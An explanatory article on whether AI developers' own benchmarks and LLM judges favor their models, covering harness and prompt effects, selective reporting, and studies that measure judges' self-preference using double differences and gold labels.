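# Do AI developers' evaluations favor their own models?

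## What it means for an evaluation to favor its maker's models

AI models are usually compared on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a language model, the announcement normally includes a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of rival models. The company often ran those tests itself, and it may have written some of them. It may also have used one of its own models to grade answers that can't be checked against a simple key. Scores reported by a model's developer are called first-party scores, and those from anyone else are called third-party scores.

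A developer that evaluates its own model could get a better score than the model deserves without cheating or noticing. This gain is called home advantage, the part of a model's score that arises because its own developer wrote, ran or graded the test, and not because of the model's quality. It can affect one test or a whole evaluation suite, which is the set of tests, with their settings and scoring rules, that a developer uses to assess models.

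### From a task to a published score

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known coding benchmark in which each task is a bug report from a public Python project. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a repair counts only if it makes the project's failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. To produce a score, somebody has to decide that repairing bugs is the skill to measure, pick the bug reports, write the instructions, give the model tools for opening and editing files, collect its output and run the tests.

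In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) write this chain as nested functions, S = A(E(I(m, P(D)))). The dataset D goes into a prompt P, the model m answers under inference settings I, a procedure E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the results into a single score S. The model is therefore only one of the inputs to the score. The formula doesn't include the choices of which skill to test and which scores to publish. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, covers those too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has separate parts on selecting benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results.

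A developer's own model could gain at each of these points, starting with the choice of task. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, which they can find in their bug trackers and support queues. This is good advice for improving a product, but the resulting suite reflects what that company's customers do, and its engineers then spend months working on those same failures. If the company later uses the suite to rank a rival whose customers want something else, the rival is at a disadvantage.

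A language model may well write an evaluation's questions. Several models wrote the tasks in *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use external software. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 71.9% of the tasks written by its own model family in all three attempts, compared with 46.4% of the rest. If Zhipu's models had written every task, the test would have produced only the higher figure.

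Selecting questions can matter as much as writing them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case in which two models each solve half of a pool of tasks, and the test keeps only the tasks that model A solved and model B failed. Model A then has a perfect score and model B has zero, even though they are equally capable. A common practice called adversarial filtering keeps only the questions that a chosen model got wrong. A developer that filters with its own model puts that model at a disadvantage, so developers' evaluations don't always favor their own models.

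Prompts can also favor the developer's own model. In its guidance on GPT-4.1, OpenAI reports that three short instructions raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20% in internal runs. Having trained the model, OpenAI was well placed to find those instructions. A rival's model in the same results table may get a stock prompt because the developer's staff don't know which instructions would help it. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work on prompts, settings and tools that goes into getting a model's best performance. Unequal elicitation is probably the easiest way for a developer to favor its own model by accident.

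A model is run through a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and limits and collects its answers. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that newer Claude models sometimes add invented fields to the command when they edit files in Pi, a harness from outside Anthropic. In one user's session Claude Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, although the edits that Ronacher inspected were correct. Older Claude models did not have the problem. Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic now trains its models in its own harness, Claude Code, or in something very similar, and Claude Code silently discards unknown fields. Willison (2026) points out that Claude's editing tool uses search and replace while OpenAI's uses patches, and that OpenAI has talked about training its models to use patches. A company that runs every model in its own harness may therefore give its own model familiar tools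 and other companies' models unfamiliar ones.

How the software collects the answer can matter more than any of this. RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark whose makers also released their own model, cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6, another developer's model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off before it reached an answer. When Berriche and colleagues fixed the fault, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. A team would look for a bug if its own model scored near zero, but would find it easier to accept that score for a rival's model.

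Some tests can grade an answer by running it as code or matching it to a key. Essays, medical advice and research reports need a reader, which is now often a judge, a language model that scores models' answers. The judge may use a rubric, a written list of criteria that it checks one by one. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants, and family preference is the same tendency toward other models from its developer or model line. Both terms describe patterns in scores and imply nothing about motives. In *League of LLMs* (2025), three OpenAI judges gave answers from their own family an average of 79.94 points and all other answers 70.94, a gap of 9 points. The gap for two DeepSeek judges was 0.85 points.

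Finally, a company can favor its own models through its choice of which results to publish. If it runs thirty benchmarks and reports only the twelve that suit its announcement, every number can be correct and readers can still come away with too high an opinion of the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a common ability scale to many benchmarks, describes one way to check whether this happens, which is to estimate models' abilities once from benchmarks on which a leading lab has published a score and once from benchmarks on which none has, then compare the two sets of estimates.

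### Three readings of a high score

A developer's model may come first on the developer's own test because it is better, because the developer cares about that skill and trained for it, or because the measurement is skewed in one of the ways above. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) divides the possible explanations for high scores on SWE-bench Verified more finely, from real engineering skill that transfers to other work, through accidental tuning to the test's format and workflow, to leaked test data in the training set. It concludes that there is no standard way to tell which of them, or which mixture, explains a high score.

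People disagree about whether training for the skill a test measures is a bias at all. The field's tradition supports the view that it isn't. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarizes the old rule: keep the test set apart, and "Anything goes on the training set." On this view, a company that wants a model to repair software should train it on repairing software, and its customers then get the ability the score measures. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test data itself, and write that using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training is "not a malpractice".

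*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* also makes the case against such training. Developers do it to different degrees, and the paper argues that one model family's apparent superiority over another may come down to how much each has practiced. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice by fine-tuning each on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. A later experiment suggests that this matters. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) ranked models on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems. The two rankings agreed much better after each model had practiced on the test at hand than they did without this practice. Mathematical ability alone cannot have produced the original rankings, since practice at the format was enough to change them.

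The dispute is partly about what the score is supposed to show. If a developer trains a model for its own coding tasks, the resulting score can support the claim that the model is best at those tasks. It supports the broader claim that the model is best at coding only if the gain also appears on other people's tests of the same skill. A gain that appears only on the developer's own tests is a home advantage, even if the developer came by it honestly. Benchmark papers are often little help in deciding which claim a score supports. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only about half of the articles discussed whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, and that nearly every paper had at least one weakness. In-house suites are harder still to interpret because training toward them is part of their purpose. Anthropic lists among the benefits of evaluations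 that they define "metrics researchers can optimize against".

### The double difference

Home advantage is hard to measure because it has to be separated from the quality of the answers and the leniency of the judge. The nine-point gap among the OpenAI judges compares OpenAI's answers with everyone else's, and *League of LLMs* acknowledges that OpenAI's models may have earned part of it by reasoning better. Comparing how a model's own judge and outside judges score the same answers controls for quality, but a lenient judge can score its own model higher than outside judges do without favoring it. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored itself much higher than outside judges did, but it was generous to every model and ranked itself last among the 25 it scored.

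Subtracting one gap from the other removes both problems. Suppose developers A and B each have a model, and each model also acts as a judge. Both judges score the same answers out of 100:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Judge B | 76 | 72 | 4 |

Judge A puts its own model 10 points ahead, and judge B puts that model 4 points ahead. The double difference is how far a judge rates its own model above the others, minus how far other judges do:

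(80 − 70) − (76 − 72) = 6 points.

The answer doesn't depend on how lenient a judge is overall, or on differences in quality that both judges score equally. If judge A gave every model five more points, its scores would be 85 and 75 and the answer would still be 6. If model A's answers were better and both judges gave them five more points, both leads would grow by five and the answer would still be 6.

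The same calculation for judge B also gives 6. Judge B rates its own model 4 points below model A, while judge A rates that model 10 points below, so the double difference is (72 − 76) − (70 − 80) = 6. The two results always match when there are only two judges, because both calculations rearrange to 80 + 72 − 70 − 76. The 6 points are therefore the two judges' combined favor, and they don't show how much comes from each. If model A's true lead is 4 points, judge B is accurate and judge A favors its own model by 6. If the true lead is 10, judge A is accurate and judge B favors its own model by 6. If it is 7, each judge favors its own model by 3. If it is 12, judge A underrates its own model by 2 and judge B favors its own by 8.

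Researchers therefore need a source for the true lead. One is a gold label, a score they accept as correct because a checkable test or human experts produced it. The other is additional judges. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score nine models on requests from working scientists, using a ten-point scale. Two of the judges, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and xAI's grok-4.5, were also among the nine models. The double difference was +0.83 for gpt-5.6-sol and +0.11 for grok-4.5, while only 0.42 points separated first place from second. Adding a third judge from outside the contest shows which judge disagrees with the other two. Those two could still be wrong, and Brueckner and colleagues say that settling the matter would take a reference from outside the panel.

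The algebra shows why a bigger panel does not escape this. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, write each score as

score = overall average + judge effect + candidate effect + interaction,

where the interaction is whatever a particular judge gives a particular candidate beyond the other terms. To get a unique solution they require the interactions to sum to zero across judges and across candidates. If every judge on the panel overrates one candidate equally, the excess goes into the candidate effect and passes for quality. What is left is favor relative to the rest of the panel.

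Even relative favor is a much better measure than the raw gap. In an experiment by Awuni and colleagues, four families of open models judged pairs of answers, and support of 0.5 means winning half the comparisons. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, and the other three judges gave it 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, and the others gave it 0.421. Each family therefore scored 0.076 higher under its own judge than under the others. The raw gap, which compares a single judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families, makes Qwen look heavily biased (0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. The effect did not shrink when the researchers added blind human verdicts as a gold label, although that label was rough, since the two annotators agreed on about two items in three.

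The subtraction assumes that judges use the scale in the same way. A judge that barely distinguishes good answers from bad will report only a small lead for any model, which can be mistaken for favor or for fairness. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had two such judges out of ten and counted their near-zero gaps in the average as if they were evidence about self-preference.

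The same calculation can be applied to test suites by taking developer A's lead on its own suite and subtracting its lead on suites that others built. Differences in difficulty then cancel out, as differences in leniency do with judges. But two suites contain different questions, whereas two judges can grade the same answers. If a developer trained its model to work with spreadsheets and filled its suite with spreadsheet tasks, the double difference will be positive even if every measurement is sound. For whole suites, the result therefore includes the effect of training for the skill as well as any skewed measurement, and separating the two requires third-party tests of the same skill.

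### When favor is systematic

Showing that developers' evaluations systematically favor their own models requires double differences in the same direction across developers, tests and time. A single large one is not enough. The best-known scandal, over Meta's Llama 4, is evidence about one release by one company. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

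Striking cases often fail the first of these conditions. In *DynamicMCPBench*, GLM-5.1 scored 25 points higher on tasks from its own family than on the rest, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 28 points higher. But MiniMax M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19 and 18.5 points lower on their own families' tasks, and the average difference across all the models whose families wrote tasks was +0.5. By contrast, all eleven models in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle images, scored themselves higher than the panel's other scores would predict. This is better evidence of a general tendency than GLM-5.1's 25-point gain, even though the average excess was only 2.6 points.

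Results also vary from test to test. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office work, four models all did better in their developers' own harnesses than in a shared one, by 2 to 29 percentage points when neither harness had extra instructions. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) made the same kind of comparison on other tasks, and the developers' harnesses outperformed one shared harness in 10 of 20 cases and another in 6 of 20.

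A result can become outdated within months. Ronacher recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar editing tools when it came out. The later Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had trouble with Pi's editing tools.

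## Do judges score their own answers too high? Experiments that control for quality

Researchers suspected self-preference almost as soon as they began using language models as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the verdicts of three early judges with those of people. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. But the judges also favored some other models, and the researchers concluded they had too little data to say whether self-preference was real. A controlled experiment would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

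The early judges were also inconsistent. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. The later experiments that compare answers in pairs therefore show each pair twice, once in each order. They also measure quality independently of the judge, using sources such as ratings by people, verdicts by other models, or an answer key.

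### Anchoring on people and on other models

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer the same 596 prompts, which produced 5,364 answers. Three trained raters scored every answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models then judged the answers with the same rubric. A regression, which finds the combination of factors that best predicts a set of numbers, accounts for each judge's scores:

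judge's score = constant + δ + β × human score + γ (own answers only) + λ (relatives' answers only) + adjustment for the quality being rated + error.

Here δ is the judge's general leniency, β is how closely its scores follow the human ones, γ is self-preference and λ is family preference. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.40 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. This is the double difference with people as the outside judge, except that β allows for the judge spreading its scores more widely or narrowly than people do.

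GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. Its scores for its own answers were especially low on faithfulness to the source text, where people saw little difference between models. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of both older Claude models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference.

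These effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But the scores were also close together, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be no larger than the self-preference they measured.

The study's weak point is its human ratings. Agreement among the three raters averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but chance agreement is more likely when most answers get high marks. If the human score is a noisy measure of quality, the regression gives it too little weight, and γ includes some of the real quality of a strong model's answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the study, so this may explain part of their apparent self-preference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-3.5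 Turbo also favored itself, the Claude judges raised the scores of weaker models in their family, and the results were similar when scores from another developer's models replaced the human ones.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used models instead of people to supply the gold labels. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which took part in the contests, voted on which of two answers was better. The resulting measure is the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

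DBG = average of [σ(q + b) − σ(q)].

Here q is how much better the judge's own answer is than its rival's, b is the judge's bias toward its own answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The first term is the chance that the judge picks its own answer, and the second is the chance that an unbiased judge would. In practice the score is the judge's win rate by its own verdicts minus its win rate by the gold labels.

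One contest from the study shows what this does to a raw gap. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered 500 general requests from a test called AlpacaEval, and each model judged the pairs:

| Source of the verdicts | Qwen's win rate | Llama's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Llama | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gold labels | 54.5% | 45.5% |

Measured against the gold labels, Qwen scores its own answers 2.2 points too low and Llama scores its own 4.5 points too high. Without those labels, Qwen would appear to favor itself, because it puts itself 4.6 points ahead of Llama. Llama's verdicts explain part of that lead, since Qwen's win rate is only 2.3 points higher when Qwen judges than when Llama does. That 2.3-point difference is Llama's overrating of itself, partly offset by Qwen's underrating of itself (4.5 − 2.2).

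That conclusion is only as good as the gold labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked them against people on 100 requests answered by two Llama models. The gold labels gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, and the two agreed on 74% of the individual verdicts. An error of three points would be enough to change the sign of Qwen's result. It would matter much less for the small judges, whose DBG scores were far higher. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points when its answers competed with Llama-3.1-70B's, while the 14B version scored 2.1. (The number before the B is a model's size in billions of parameters.)

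Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge can get a high DBG score without favoring any model. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win 10% of their contests, and it picks winners at random. It will give itself a win rate of 50%, so its DBG score will be 40 points.

### When the judge gets the question wrong

Questions with a checkable answer make it possible to look at a judge's mistakes directly. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). The analysis concentrates on comparisons in which exactly one answer was right. A judge's vote for itself is then legitimate if its own answer was the right one and harmful if it was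 the wrong one. This gives two measures:

legitimate share = votes for its own right answers ÷ all votes for its own answers,

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answers ÷ all comparisons in which its own answer was wrong.

A judge's votes for itself can be mostly legitimate even if it usually votes for itself when it is wrong. On MATH500, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate, because it was usually right. When it was wrong and the other model was right, it still voted for itself 86.2% of the time. This harmful rate is less reliable than it looks, because it averages seven rivals equally. The rate was 100% against five of them, including models so weak that they can't often have been right where Qwen was wrong, but 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small.

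Even a reliable harmful rate would leave its cause open. A model that believes a wrong answer will probably mark it as correct no matter who wrote it, and a model that has no idea will guess. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer over the rival's) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer over the rival's).

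The two terms have the same rival answer and the same question difficulty, and differ only in who wrote the wrong answer. Open-ended tasks have no simply wrong answers, so the comparison uses answers that the gold labels rate as worse than the rival's.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to four earlier lines of research, including the experiments by both Chen groups. Across 37,448 comparisons, judges had chosen other models' bad answers often enough to account for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

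The check also explains the very large DBG score of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows how often Qwen judges of different sizes chose the worse answer on AlpacaEval when the better one came from Llama-3.1-70B. The middle column is the difference between the other two.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
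| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was indeed choosing at random, picking the worse answer half the time regardless of which model wrote it. Larger judges made fewer mistakes, but the share of those mistakes that favored their own answers grew with model size. On this evidence, larger models are better judges but also more biased toward their own answers, the opposite of what their DBG scores suggested.

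The self-preference that remained after the check varied a good deal by task. On MATH500, seven of the eleven judges had an excess below zero. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B picked its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, and 23.3 points of that remained after the check. GPT-4 favored other models when judging summaries of one set of news articles. It chose its own worse summaries 49.2% of the time and other models' worse summaries about 18 points more often.

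Two wrong answers may not be equally wrong, and if the substitute answers were better than the judge's own, the check would hide real self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and separately using only models of similar overall ability. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

The check isolates favor that depends on who wrote the answer, so it doesn't show that 90% of the advantage from judging oneself is an illusion. A model can also gain from judging itself because it judges worst on the questions it gets wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and fail on different questions. Model A is the judge, and it grades accurately where it knows the answer and guesses at random where it doesn't. On the 20 questions that only B got wrong, A spots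 the mistake every time and wins all 20. On the 20 that only A got wrong, A's guesses give it about 10 wins that it should have lost. A therefore beats B by about 30 to 10, even though the two models are equally good.

In that example the excess is zero, since A would have tossed the same coin for any model's wrong answer. A still gained 10 wins by being the judge, and B would have gained them if it had judged instead. In research on whether models favor themselves as such, this gain is a measurement artifact, and Roytburg and colleagues are right to remove it. But in a developer's results table, it still gives the developer's model an advantage when that model is the judge.

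Real judges do make their errors in the cases this example assumes. Qwen2.5-72B picked the right answer in 92.4% of the MATH500 comparisons where only one answer was right, but it usually voted for itself when its own answer was wrong. The 10.4% is therefore a good estimate of how much measured self-preference depends on authorship in these experiments, but it is probably lower than what a model gains when it judges its own contest.

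### Answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests from 20 models, most of them newer than the ones above. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

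Each model then judged pairs of equal answers, in both orders. The measure of self-preference is

β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it picks a given answer in both orders when other models wrote the pair. (This β has nothing to do with the one in *Play Favorites*.) The baseline is necessary because an inconsistent judge will rarely pick anything twice. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β was +0.307. That was the highest of the 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, because it picked its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

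Eight models favored themselves, nine favored other models, and three were close to neutral. Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could tell a clearly better answer from a clearly worse one, and seven of the 20 did so less than 80% of the time. Among the 13 that passed, six favored themselves (β above +0.08) and four favored other models (β below −0.08). These biases largely offset each other, so the average β was only about +0.03.

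The paired answers may not have been equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on an average answer, more than twice the threshold for treating two answers as equal. Some pairs must therefore have contained a better answer, and a judge that correctly preferred its own better answer would have looked biased. A check by three experts gives the method some support. They sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, even though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult ones.

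Subtracting the baseline, ρ₀, also does not cancel a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The formula for ρ₀ counts every pair twice, once with each answer as the one to be picked, so ρ₀ equals half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever the judge prefers. If a judge prefers long answers and also writes them, that preference stays in β. This makes it harder to tell why a judge favors its own answers. It matters less for the size of the advantage, since a developer's model gains from a shared preference just as it would if the judge recognized its own answers.

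*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested judges on choices instead of written answers. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a pool of 200, then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. The raw gaps were large and went in both directions. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 above and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 above, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 below. However, nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

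After adjusting for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, the study found an average self-preference of +0.181 points. Almost all of this came from the two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad. Without those two judges, the average was +0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). Individual judges can still be biased when the average is near zero, as with Yang and colleagues' 20 models. When the analysis let self-preference vary by judge, the typical spread was roughly half a point.

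*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), published three months later, found by contrast that every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favorably than outside judges ranked the same answers. The effect persisted after adjustments for the order of the answers and for generous scoring, and it was no weaker without a rubric.

Both studies may be right. The medical answers were prose, whereas a selection of story elements has no wording of its own, so a judge that responds to familiar phrasing could favor its own medical answers but not its own story selections. The outside judges are also an imperfect standard of quality, because they may favor their own answers too. If they rank those answers higher, they push the others down, and the medical result, like the double difference between two judges, shows the judges' combined favoritism rather than each judge's share.

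### Are stronger models fairer judges?

The experiments consistently show that raw gaps exaggerate self-preference, and that judges differ too much for one correction to suit them all. A single judge's self-preference also varies between tests. In Roytburg and colleagues' check, Llama-3.1-8B had an excess of +9.1 points for truthfulness and +6.8 on AlpacaEval, but −4.7 on MATH500 and −7.6 on a reading test. Models from the same company don't seem to behave alike either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored itself in *Play Favorites*, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the model that most favored others in Yang and colleagues' experiment. In that same experiment, DeepSeek-V3-0324 was close to neutral at +0.024, but its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, had the second-highest score, +0.226. A developer that upgrades its judge would therefore have to measure the new one's self-preference.

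Studies have reached different conclusions about whether stronger models are fairer judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger judges had lower DBG scores. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger judges were more likely to vote for their own wrong answers, at least on mathematics and exam questions. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship. Of their 20 judges, LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best at recognizing clearly better answers, with 87% correct, but it also favored itself the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as accurate, at 84%, and was the most biased against itself.

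Most of this disagreement comes from two different meanings of "fair". Roytburg and colleagues split the total bias of a judge into two parts:

bias = (share of contests it should lose × how often it picks itself in those) − (share it should win × how often it fails to pick itself in those).

A stronger model should lose fewer contests, which can shrink the first part, undeserved wins, even if the model picks itself more often when it should lose. Suppose a weak model should lose 80% of its contests and picks itself in half of those, so it wins 40% of all its contests undeservedly. A strong model that should lose 10% and picks itself in 80% of those wins only 8% undeservedly. The strong model is fairer when measured by total undeserved wins, but less fair when measured by how often it picks itself when it should lose. The Qwen judges in the table above show that these two measures can move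 in opposite directions.

Making the judge reason before it decides might help. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' experiment, this cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-14B voted for its own wrong answers on MATH500 from 59.5% to 27.0%, and other judges also improved. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their check in place. Without written reasoning, the same model was 2.8 points less likely to pick its own wrong answer than another model's, but with reasoning it was 18.4 points more likely to pick its own. Reasoning may make a judge better at finding other models' mistakes without making it equally good at finding its own. Yang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation first sometimes raised self-preference slightly, and they got better results by having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time.

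The important comparisons in a developer's results table are between models of similar strength, and strong judges' low totals are less reassuring there. For example, on MMLU questions where only one of the two answers was right, 92.7% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate when it was compared with the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, but only 45.0% were when it was compared with GPT-4o.

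## Why judges favor their own and related models

A judge may recognize its own text, give higher marks to wording that is predictable to it, make the same mistakes as the model it is judging, or respond to the name attached to the answer. Familiar wording and shared mistakes could also lead it to favor other models from the same company, or models that learned from its output. The right remedy depends on the cause, because removing a model's name from an answer is much easier than removing its style.

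### Recognizing its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarized articles from two news collections. The researchers then showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model and asked, in separate prompts, which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 did so reliably only when a person had written the other summary.

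The researchers then fine-tuned, or further trained, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on 500 examples, both models identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their preference for those summaries also rose, roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. Training on one news collection had the same effect on summaries from the other.

Panickssery and colleagues checked two other explanations. Training of any kind might raise self-preference, so they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or counting their vowels. These copies also showed about as much self-preference as their recognition scores would predict. Training might also have made the models' summaries both better and easier to recognize. But judges slightly preferred the summaries from before training, giving the new ones an average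 score of 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation, because preference changed when the researchers changed recognition. But the training may have changed more than recognition. It rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the question about quality used the same kind of pair in the same format, so the model may have carried over the habit of choosing its own. Training also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could strengthen the correlation. The unrelated tasks make these explanations less likely but don't rule them out. Panickssery and colleagues say that proving the cause would take tools for examining models' inner workings that did not yet exist.

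Models are also often bad at recognizing their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell if they had written a passage. With ten possible authors, a model that always said no would be right about 90% of the time, and most of the models did worse. When they had to name the author, their answers were close to random. Comparing two texts is easier than judging one alone, which may partly explain the difference from GPT-4's 73.5%.

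Recognizing an output as its own may still increase a judge's self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found much stronger self-preference for outputs that judges identified as their own. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the self-preference ratio for those outputs was 1.88, where 1 means no self-preference. But a high rating could instead make a judge more likely to identify an answer as its own.

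### Familiar wording

A judge could favor its own text without recognizing it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a whole text is to the model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the tokens in the text. Suppose a model gives the three words of a reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The reply is as unpredictable as three choices among four equally likely words. If each word had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. Models tend to find their own text predictable because they choose likely words when they write.

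Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models. They first measured self-preference in eight judges:

bias = P(judge picks its own reply, when people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other reply, when people prefer that one).

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other, and the difference is its bias score, 0.520. Three of the eight judges had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own replies. GPT-4's score is probably too high. People preferred its reply in 88% of the comparisons, and some of the votes for the other reply may have been careless. If GPT-4 correctly chose its own reply in those cases, it would look more biased than it is.

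The researchers then grouped the pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Of the six open models they tested this way, four favored predictable replies more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the six also chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text. Their analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because they could not get its perplexities.

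Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that self-preference remained even when all the outputs compared were highly predictable to the judge. The self-preference ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical test.

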